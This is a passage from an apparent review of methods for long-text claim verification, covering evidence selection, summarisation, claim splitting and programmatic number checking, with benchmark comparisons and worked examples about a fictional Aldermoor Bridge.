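Keeping only the five best passages raised accuracy on all three tasks, but reordering the passages without removing any did almost as well. On NoLiMa, selection raised accuracy by 12.6 points and reordering by 11.4. Much of the benefit of selection may therefore come from moving the evidence closer to the question. Reordering was slightly better when the answer consisted of several values, probably because the five selected passages did not always contain them all.

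Selection can help more with very long texts. *UNREAL* (Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2026) split a text into passages averaging 140 tokens and ranked them using the language model's own internal vectors. The same model then read the highest-ranked passages with their wording unchanged. At 128,000 tokens, this raised accuracy on NoLiMa from 1.0% to 24.83%. On LV-Eval, a set of questions about long documents, it raised the F1 score from 49.97 to 54.66 at 256,000 words. For texts of about 32,000 tokens or more, selecting passages was also faster than reading the full text.

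On NoLiMa, accuracy rose at first as more passages brought in more of the evidence, then fell as further passages brought in more distractors.

The same method also searched 21 million Wikipedia passages and gave the best five to a model. On HotpotQA, whose questions require linking facts, the model gave exactly the right answer 28.5% of the time with no passages, 52.6% with the selected passages and 64.3% with only the annotated evidence, which represents perfect selection. On the harder MuSiQue questions, the figures were 6.8%, 16.9% and 47.5%. The method achieved two-thirds of the gain from perfect selection on HotpotQA, but only a quarter on MuSiQue. With passages found by keyword search, the model did slightly worse on MuSiQue than with no passages.

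The method found complete evidence for HOVER claims more often than the alternatives did, but Kinderman and colleagues didn't test whether this improved verdicts. They also limited their long-text tests to questions that depend on a small part of the text.

In claim checking, the closest method to this approach is *BiDeV*'s filter, which discards irrelevant paragraphs. Liu and colleagues found that removing the filter lowered macro-F1 even with gold evidence, but their chart of the results has no printed values. Removing the step that generates questions about vague descriptions in the claim lowered macro-F1 more.

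*BiDeV* also varied the number of retrieved passages from two to ten. Its system kept improving as the number grew, while ProgramFC, which has no such filter, improved and then got worse. This is consistent with the filter protecting the verifier from irrelevant passages, but the two systems also handle claims differently, so the filter may not be the only reason.

The size of each selected piece matters too. Upravitelev and colleagues scored 0.572 when they searched for groups of four consecutive sentences and 0.452 when they searched for single sentences. The bridge paragraph has four sentences, so a group could include both the date and the name of the bridge it belongs to. A single sentence about the ferry company would leave the verifier without the name of the bridge that had opened. But ten groups contain four times as much text as ten sentences, which may account for some of the improvement.

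### Deleting tokens

Qwen2.5-7B did worse with text shortened by LLMLingua-2 than with the full text on every task in the comparison. On RULER questions that required several facts, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 40.0%. On a task that hides one key among many similar ones, it fell from 94.3% to 2.2%. LLMLingua-2 probably deleted parts of the keys, so the model could no longer match them exactly.

Deletion lowered accuracy on shorter texts as well as long ones. On questions that needed one fact, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 56.2% at 4,000 tokens and from 71.4% to 46.6% at 64,000. The other three models in the comparison had similar losses.

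These results cover only the default settings of one method that doesn't use the question, so they don't rule out token deletion in general. But token deletion is especially risky for claim checking. A summary of the bridge paragraph for a general reader could reasonably omit the date, and deleting a single "not" can reverse a sentence. A method that doesn't use the claim has no basis for choosing which of these small words and numbers to keep.

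### Summarising each source

Summaries can combine facts that a passage filter would leave in separate passages. *IMRRF* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) retrieves Wikipedia passages and adds facts from Wikidata, a database of linked facts. Given the claim, GPT-4o summarises the relevant evidence and writes further evidence from its own knowledge. A smaller model, FLAN-T5-XL, gives the verdict from the summary and the evidence GPT-4o wrote, without the original passages.

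Li and colleagues measured each part's contribution by running the system with and without summaries for three combinations of evidence. Each cell gives accuracy without summaries, then with them.

| Evidence | FEVEROUS | HOVER, two facts | HOVER, three facts | HOVER, four facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 69.11 → 69.04 | 67.58 → 70.16 | 61.53 → 60.44 | 58.71 → 60.44 |
| Wikipedia and Wikidata | 69.51 → 70.09 | 68.92 → 73.45 | 59.13 → 62.83 | 57.94 → 60.54 |
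| Wikipedia, Wikidata and GPT-4o's knowledge | 74.95 → 75.02 | 72.20 → 73.98 | 65.67 → 66.92 | 61.02 → 63.07 |

(The 74.95 comes from a chart that disagrees with the paper's text, which implies about 72.5.)

With Wikipedia passages alone, summarising raised accuracy on the two- and four-fact claims, lowered it by about a point on the three-fact claims and made almost no difference on FEVEROUS. When the evidence also included Wikidata, summarising raised accuracy on all four sets. Without summaries, adding Wikidata had lowered accuracy on the three- and four-fact claims. Summaries therefore seem to help more when the evidence is noisier, which would also explain why Sun, Wang and Xu gained from condensing search results.

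But GPT-4o was given the claim, so some of the gain may come from the stronger model doing the verifier's reasoning, as with Mixtral's summaries for Vicuna. In the paper's example, the claim is that the Kentucky Department of Corrections has its headquarters along the Kentucky River. A passage places the headquarters in a building in Frankfort. The summary adds that the area is next to the river, and the system answers "supported". But a building in a riverside town isn't necessarily on the river, and a verifier that reads only the summary may miss the extra step.

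*ClaimCheck* summarises each web article in at most five sentences, or discards it if it contains nothing relevant. The summariser is a model with four billion parameters, and its input includes the claim. The full system scored 76.4% on the development portion of AVeriTeC, compared with 75.2% for an earlier system whose model had 70 billion parameters. But the experiments don't include a version without summaries, so it isn't clear how much the summaries contributed.

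The quality of the summaries seems to matter. When the summariser wrote without reasoning first, accuracy on a sample of 100 claims fell from 75% to 66%. The summariser can also have trouble with long texts. The small model sometimes failed to shorten the article. Given a long prompt, it tended to summarise the entire prompt and repeat much of the text, which passed the noise on to the next step.

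The instructions for the final verdict create another risk, because the model must answer "refuted" if it finds no credible source that supports the claim. If the summariser dropped the only source supporting a true claim, the system would reject the claim instead of abstaining. Results on AVeriTeC are unlikely to show this problem clearly, because most of the dataset's claims are labelled "refuted".

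### Reciting the evidence first

Du and colleagues, who showed that length can hurt performance even without distracting text, also tested having the model shorten the text itself. The model first reads the long text and recites everything relevant to the problem. It then solves the problem from a second prompt that contains only the problem and the recited evidence.

They tried this with Mistral-7B on their word problems, lengthened with essays.

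| Tokens of added text | None | 3,750 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 26,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 70.6% | 49.3% | 43.4% | 41.6% | 35.5% |
| Reciting first | 76.2% | 71.4% | 66.7% | 69.1% | 66.7% |

At 26,250 tokens, reciting the relevant facts before solving the problem raised accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also added 5.6 points when there were no essays to remove, so shortening the text can't explain the whole gain. Reciting the facts may help by itself.

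The gains were smaller for GPT-4o on two sets of RULER questions. The largest was on the harder set at 32,000 tokens, where accuracy rose from 68.4% to 72.4%. At 128,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 65.4% on the harder set and stayed at 88.2% on the easier one.

Recitation depends on the model finding the right text. This was easy in the word problems because the information came at the start. Du and colleagues found that failed recall made open models less accurate on RULER than answering directly, though they don't report the figures. The method therefore suits a model that can find the decisive fact but has trouble using it in a long text. A model that overlooks the clause about the ferry company won't recite it, and it can't look again when it gets the second prompt.

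A program could check the recited text word for word against the source, but it couldn't tell whether the model had left out another sentence that contradicts it.

### Contradictions are not noise

Some filters are meant to remove misleading documents as well as irrelevant ones. In *Sieve and Sage*, Won, An and Lee (2026) train a small classifier to detect whether any document retrieved for a question conflicts with the right answer. For example, one document might name the Burj Khalifa as the world's tallest building while another names Taipei 101. When the classifier detects a conflict, the system abstains without running the larger model.

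Filtering out documents that contradict the others is a sensible precaution in answering questions, where such documents may well be wrong. But in claim checking, the contradiction may be the decisive fact. If one article dates the opening of the Aldermoor Bridge to 1987 and another to 1978, a filter that treats disagreement as noise would hide the best reason to doubt a claim about the date. On AVeriTeC, it could also remove the basis for a verdict of conflicting evidence.

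Won and colleagues did not design their system to check claims, and it rejects the whole set of documents instead of deleting the evidence for one side. But any filter built for question answering could have a similar weakness, because it selects text that helps answer the question, while checking a claim also requires text that shows the claim is wrong. A filter for claims should therefore select evidence about the opening date, whichever year that evidence gives.

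### Reading the whole document

The alternative is to keep the evidence whole. In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) built a small, fast verifier that reads up to 32,000 tokens and marks the parts of a chatbot's answer that a document doesn't support. They argue that checking a document in separate pieces fails when the evidence is spread over several sections. They also note that relevant text, such as a contract's termination clause, may be far from the beginning.

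The test used 337 answers about documents averaging about 17,500 tokens, with false statements inserted into half the answers. The verifier's recall for false material was 0.55, compared with 0.06 for a verifier limited to 8,000 tokens.

The verifier with the shorter input limit had to cut off part of the text in 95% of cases. The experiment therefore shows that cutting a document at a fixed point is a bad way to shorten it, but not that reading everything is better than selecting relevant passages. The recall of 0.06 is also surprising. A verifier should mark a statement as unsupported when it can't find support for it, so missing evidence should cause false alarms, but this one apparently accepted most of the statements it couldn't check.

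Reading a whole document also doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The longer verifier still missed almost half of the false material, and in a separate test its underlying model had difficulty connecting words more than about 4,000 tokens apart. On short documents, the longer verifier was slightly worse than the 8,000-token verifier at detecting answers with unsupported material, with an F1 score of 77.0 against 79.2.

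### When does shortening help?

A simple calculation shows how reliable a filter has to be. Let *f* be the verifier's accuracy with the full text, *s* its accuracy with only the decisive evidence, and *m* its accuracy when that evidence is missing. If the filter keeps the evidence with probability *r*, shortening raises accuracy when

*r* > (*f* − *m*) / (*s* − *m*).

Three earlier results give rough values. Two come from the experiment that placed gold evidence from FEVEROUS in the middle of an article about llamas. The third comes from Guan and colleagues' test of ChatGPT on FEVER, which mixed the gold passage with nine random ones.

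| Verifier | Full text (*f*) | Evidence alone (*s*) | Evidence missing (*m*) | How often the filter must keep the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, at its best length | 63% | 82% | 62% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, at its worst length | 76% | 82% | 64% | 67% |
| ChatGPT, ten short passages | 91.5% | 94.4% | 61.5% | 91% |

Almost any filter would help Qwen2.5-7B, because the long text had already erased nearly all of its gain from the evidence. ChatGPT lost so little to the random passages that a filter would have to keep the gold passage at least 91% of the time to help. The calculation assumes that when the filter keeps the evidence, it removes everything else. A real filter leaves some distractors behind, so it would usually have to keep the evidence more often than this.

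A filter is more likely to drop a necessary fact when a claim links several. If it keeps each necessary fact 90% of the time, independently of the others, it keeps both facts for 81% of two-fact claims but all four for only 66% of four-fact claims, which is just below what Qwen3-32B needs. So a filter that scores well on single passages may still lower accuracy on claims like those in HOVER.

Mistakes in shortening do less harm if the original text stays available. EACon scored higher when the verifier kept the passages alongside the summaries, and reordering worked almost as well as selection for Qwen2.5-7B. But both keep the text long, and verifiers can lose accuracy with length. A verifier could instead read the shortened evidence first and return to the full text before abstaining or rejecting a claim for lack of support. None of these experiments tested this approach. It could recover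 a date that the filter had dropped, but if a summary wrongly gave the year as 1987, the verifier would accept a claim with the same error without checking the full text.

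## Does it help to check a claim piece by piece?

Claim splitting changes what the verifier has to judge, unlike filters and summaries, which change the evidence it reads. In EACon, splitting raised scores more than the keyword summaries did in most cases.

A longer claim about the bridge shows why it might help: "The Aldermoor Bridge, which Ruth Callan designed with a single concrete tower, carries the coast road over the Wenn and opened in 1987." It splits into four statements:

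- Ruth Callan designed the Aldermoor Bridge.
- The Aldermoor Bridge has a single concrete tower.
- The Aldermoor Bridge carries the coast road over the Wenn.
- The Aldermoor Bridge opened in 1987.

A verifier that judges the full claim by how well its overall meaning fits the evidence could let the matching designer, tower, road and river outweigh the wrong year. The year is the main thing left to check in the last statement.

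Leaving a claim whole seems to cause errors of this kind. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a model trained to split claims. When the model did not split a statement with several parts, the system tended to accept it on evidence for only some of those parts.

### How small errors add up

Most systems accept a claim only if they accept every part. If a verifier accepts each true part 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it accepts a true claim with four parts only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time. The table extends this to claims with one false part, assuming the verifier catches a false part 70% of the time.

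| Parts | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Accuracy if half the claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 90% | 72% | 80.9% |
| 4 | 81% | 74% | 77.9% |
| 8 | 66% | 79% | 72.7% |

Splitting a four-part claim therefore helps only if the verifier would judge the whole claim correctly less than about 78% of the time. The rise in rejected false claims comes entirely from the verifier judging true parts to be false. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, and if they tend to occur together on the same claims, fewer true claims are wrongly rejected.

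### What a claim can lose

Splitting can also change what a claim means. Suppose the claim is that the ferry company sold its boats before the Aldermoor Bridge opened, but the paragraph about the bridge implies that the company sold them afterwards. A careless split gives "The ferry company sold its boats" and "The Aldermoor Bridge opened". Both statements are true, but neither includes the word "before", which made the original claim false.

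A part can also lose the context that identifies its subject, as EACon's statement about the coach did. If the last of the four statements became "The bridge opened in 1987", a distractor article about another of Callan's bridges that opened that year would appear to support it.

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) looked at cases where a verifier judged a text correctly as a whole but wrongly once it was split into parts. They found both of these problems, along with parts that repeated one another and parts that added or altered information. FactScore, which breaks text into the smallest possible facts, often split too far, while VeriScore, which keeps only statements that can be checked against evidence, tended to leave things out. For example, VeriScore dropped a sentence about what a Russian fighter jet's success would depend on.

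These errors are not inevitable. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a system for checking answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 splits examined by hand, or 9%. Five slightly changed the meaning, three left a statement partly unsplit, and two contained a reference with no clear subject. Correcting the faulty splits changed the system's scores by an average of only 0.006 across the 120 cases.

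### Which verifiers and claims benefit

Hu and colleagues compared three methods of splitting a text with checking it whole, using several verifiers and retrieved evidence. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a verifier's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing would score about 50%. WiCE is both a set of 382 claims from Wikipedia and a splitting method. FELM is a set of ChatGPT answers, of which they used 184.

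| Texts and verifier | Whole text | VeriScore | WiCE method | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| WiCE claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| FELM answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| FELM answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

They conclude that splitting tends to help weak verifiers and hurt strong ones, but their results only partly fit this. AlignScore, the weakest verifier, gained at most 2.1 points and stayed close to guessing, while GPT-4o-mini, which they consider the strongest, gained 2.0 points with VeriScore. The harm from splitting too finely is clearer. FactScore produced the most parts, an average of 3.9 per WiCE claim and 8.7 per FELM answer, and had the lowest score in three of the four rows.

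To explain the pattern, Hu and colleagues write the gain from splitting as

gain = *A*(parts) × (1 − *E*) − *A*(whole) × (1 − *e*),

where *A* is the verifier's accuracy on texts of that complexity, *E* is the error that splitting and the separate searches for each part introduce, and *e* is the error from a single search. Suppose *e* is negligible. A weak verifier that is right about 70% of whole claims and 90% of parts gains from splitting as long as *E* is below 22%. A strong one that is right about 88% and 92% gains only if *E* is below about 4%. Hu and colleagues didn't measure *E*, and the formula uses the accuracy on a single part, so it leaves out the way errors add up over several.

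In another experiment, they made texts of different lengths by joining one to nine statements from Bing Chat answers. GPT-4o then split each text into a fixed number of parts. For single statements, the F1 score fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For texts of nine statements, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. So splitting can help with long texts, but most claims in FEVER are closer to a single statement.

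Better splits recovered some of the losses. When Hu and colleagues had a model check its own splits for errors and correct them, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on FELM with FactScore rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its score on whole answers. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) instead trains a small model to decide how finely to split claims for a particular verifier, because the best part size differs between verifiers.

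In tests reported in *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the verifier of the same name, splitting claims also multiplied the cost of checking by two to four. Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's performance and had mixed effects on specialised verifiers. The paper advises against splitting until it brings a clear gain in accuracy.

### Giving each part its own evidence

Splitting a claim into parts does not reduce the irrelevant text if every part comes with the same long evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested whether matching the evidence to each part makes a difference. They split 399 Twitter rumours into 1,169 parts, and annotators marked the relevant passages and the correct verdict for each part. Qwen3-14B then judged each whole claim from a prompt that listed its parts.

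| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The claim and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| The parts, with all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| The same, with the correct verdict on each part | 0.587 |
| The parts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| The same, with the correct verdict on each part | 0.627 |

Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting a claim helps when each part has its own evidence and a reliable verdict. But a real verifier doesn't have the correct verdicts for the parts, and without them, splitting with matched evidence did slightly worse than not splitting. Even with the correct verdicts, the model scored only 0.627, which suggests it combined the parts badly or the labels for the claims didn't follow from the labels for their parts.

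When Qwen3-14B's predicted verdicts replaced the correct ones, the score was 0.596 with matched evidence but only 0.434 with repeated evidence. Wrong verdicts on the parts can therefore lower the score substantially. Repeating the evidence without any verdicts also lowered macro-F1 by 0.067 on MMM-Fact, a larger fact-checking dataset.

Akhter and colleagues argue that abstaining on a part does less harm than getting it wrong. A second model abstained on 35% of parts, compared with 16% for Qwen3-14B, and was much less accurate on the parts overall. With matched evidence, its verdicts still led to nearly the same score on whole claims, 0.584. But that score varied widely between runs, so the comparison only weakly supports the argument.

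### Using one answer to word the next part

Many parts of a claim only make sense once the verifier has checked an earlier part. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore split claims step by step in *Fact in Fragments*. GPT-3.5 extracts one part, checks it against retrieved evidence and explains its verdict, then uses that explanation to word the next part. One HOVER claim mentions the training ground of "a Catalan football club" and then an ambassador of "that football club". The system identifies the club as FC Barcelona when it checks the first part, then puts the name into the second.

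The same example shows how an error can spread from one part of a claim to the next. The second part concerns an ambassador who appeared in the film *Kickboxer: Retaliation*. The system's explanation of that part mistakenly refers to Lionel Messi, and the mistake carries over into the third part. The Barcelona player in the film was Ronaldinho. Both men won the two awards that the claim mentions, so the system could reach the right verdict after checking the wrong person.

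On HOVER, accuracy was 78.87% with the full system, 77.66% when the claim was split in one step, and 77.04% when it was not split. (The paper's running-time comparison instead lists 77.04% for one-step splitting.) Withholding the explanations from later steps lowered accuracy by only 0.13 points, so passing them on seems to have helped little.

The system also scored 77.16% with no retrieved evidence or worked examples, only 1.71 points below the full system's score. GPT-3.5 probably judged many of these claims from memory or from hints in their wording. We can therefore learn little from this test about whether splitting a claim helps a verifier find or judge a fact in the evidence.

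### Going back to the full claim

Another fix is to check the parts and then the whole claim. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) splits each claim into up to six fixed slots: who, what, when, where, why and how. For each slot, the model quotes evidence that supports or contradicts it, and the system combines the results into a verdict. The model then rechecks the evidence against the full claim. A quotation that explicitly supports the whole claim changes a negative verdict to "supported", and one that contradicts the claim changes "supported" to "refuted".

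The table shows accuracy on 1,000 FEVER claims with gold evidence. "Ordinary splitting" means dividing a claim into as many facts as it contains.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim | 88.2% | 81.7% | 88.7% |
| Six slots | 64.6% | 69.0% | 61.1% |
| Six slots, then full claim | 84.5% | 74.7% | 78.7% |
| Ordinary splitting | 87.2% | 88.1% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary splitting, then full claim | 88.1% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

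Splitting claims into slots lowered Gemma's accuracy by 27.6 points, the largest drop in the study. Rechecking the full claim recovered 17.6 of those points. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset where splitting lowered accuracy, rechecking recovered 53.2% of the loss.

Most of the losses came from the fixed slots. Ordinary splitting never lost more than 7.4 points on any of the four datasets, and on FEVER it beat the whole-claim method with two of the three models. FEVER claims usually contain about one fact, so splitting leaves many of them almost unchanged. Some of the gain there may therefore come from differences between the prompts.

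Dey and Collomosse also used a separate language inference model to measure how often the evidence a model quoted for a "supported" verdict implied the claim. In one of their examples, the verdict was correct but the quoted text gave a different date. When Gemma judged whole FEVER claims, its quotations implied the claim in only 49.7% of its "supported" verdicts. Ordinary splitting raised this to 68.1%, and the figure rose for every model and dataset. This fits the idea that splitting makes a verifier look for the specific fact, though a verifier may also quote more evidence when it quotes some for each part.

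Rechecking the full claim partly reversed this improvement. After ordinary splitting, the recheck raised accuracy in most cases but lowered the share of well-supported verdicts in 11 of 12, because the models accepted more claims. The recheck restores lost context, but it also lets the verifier go back to judging the claim by its general resemblance to the evidence.

The slots seem to have made false acceptances more common. When the models checked each FEVER and SciFact claim as a whole, about 12% of the claims they accepted were not supported, according to the annotators. With slots and the recheck, the figure was 24%. The first figure leaves out some of Llama's verdicts, so the two aren't exactly comparable. A model can find text for every slot even when the text doesn't support the claim. With several documents, it could take the designer from an article about the Aldermoor Bridge and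 the date from an article about another bridge.

### Checking numbers with a program

Once the date is in a statement of its own, a simple program could compare it with the evidence, applying the same rule every time. Fine-tuning on altered numbers taught Qwen3-8B to make such comparisons, but the skill carried over poorly to a different dataset.

*Beyond fabrication*, the study of numbers in AI-written papers, shows why finding a number in the evidence isn't enough to verify a claim. Annotators found 53 numbers without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the files of the AI agent that wrote the paper, but as the result of a different experiment or as a different quantity. They are distractors, like "1987" in an article about the wrong bridge. In two samples, a program that only checked whether a number appeared anywhere in the files accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

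The study's checker therefore takes three steps:

1. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number.
2. It scores how many words the entry's label shares with the text around the number in the paper, and requires a minimum score.
3. It repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, and accepts the claim only if the real number scores higher than all of them.

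For example, a paper gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits" and accepted the claim. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files. The best match was a configuration setting whose label had little in common with the paper's sentence, so the checker did not accept it.

The table compares the checker with Claude Opus 5.5 on 129 claims. Annotators judged 94 of these traceable to the right result. The model saw the text around each number and the three best-matching entries.

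| Method | Claims accepted | Correctly accepted | Precision | Share of traceable claims found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere | 127 | 94 | 0.74 | 100% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 0.89 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 0.89 | 97% |
| Both accept | 52 | 51 | 0.98 | 54% |

Requiring the checker and the model to agree removed five of the checker's six errors without losing any of its correct answers. Compared with the model alone, it removed ten of 11 errors but lost 40 correct answers. The precision of 0.89 overstates how well the model rejected bad claims, because most of the claims were traceable. Across all the labelled data, Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model, accepted 19 of the 47 numbers that were real but came from the wrong source.

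### What exact matching cannot judge

The checker would skip the bridge claim because it ignores whole numbers, including years. A version that checked years could still go wrong. The statement "The Aldermoor Bridge opened in 1987" shares the words "bridge" and "opened" with "Callan's second bridge opened in 1987". The study's formula gives the two a score of about 0.52, far above the minimum of 0.12, and no nearby year matches. This version would accept the false date because it gives the bridge's name no more weight than any other word.

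Requiring an exact match for names would prevent that error, but it would also reject "Red Devils" as a name for Manchester United and fail on the many HOVER claims that replace a name with a description. Exact number matching can't recognize 212F and 100C as the same temperature unless someone programs the conversion. It also can't determine that $24.9 million fails to support "more than $25 million" without interpreting the words around the number, and it can't check relations such as "before" and "because".

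Looser matching isn't necessarily better. When the researchers replaced shared words with embedding similarity, at a threshold set for similar precision, the checker found only 21% of the traceable claims. The labels in result files depend on exact terms, and embeddings blur the differences between those terms.

A failed match is also poor evidence that a claim is false. In a sample not used to develop the checker, annotators judged 19 of the 31 claims it didn't accept to be traceable. A verifier that treated all 31 as refuted would have been wrong about most of them. The researchers recommend using the checker to accept claims and sending the rest to a person, with a language model to help sort them.

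In another sample, the checker missed 37 traceable claims. Of these, 13 had the right entry but scored just below the minimum, typically because the sentence reported several numbers and so shared a smaller proportion of its words with any one label. Splitting those sentences first might have recovered some of the claims, but the study didn't test this.
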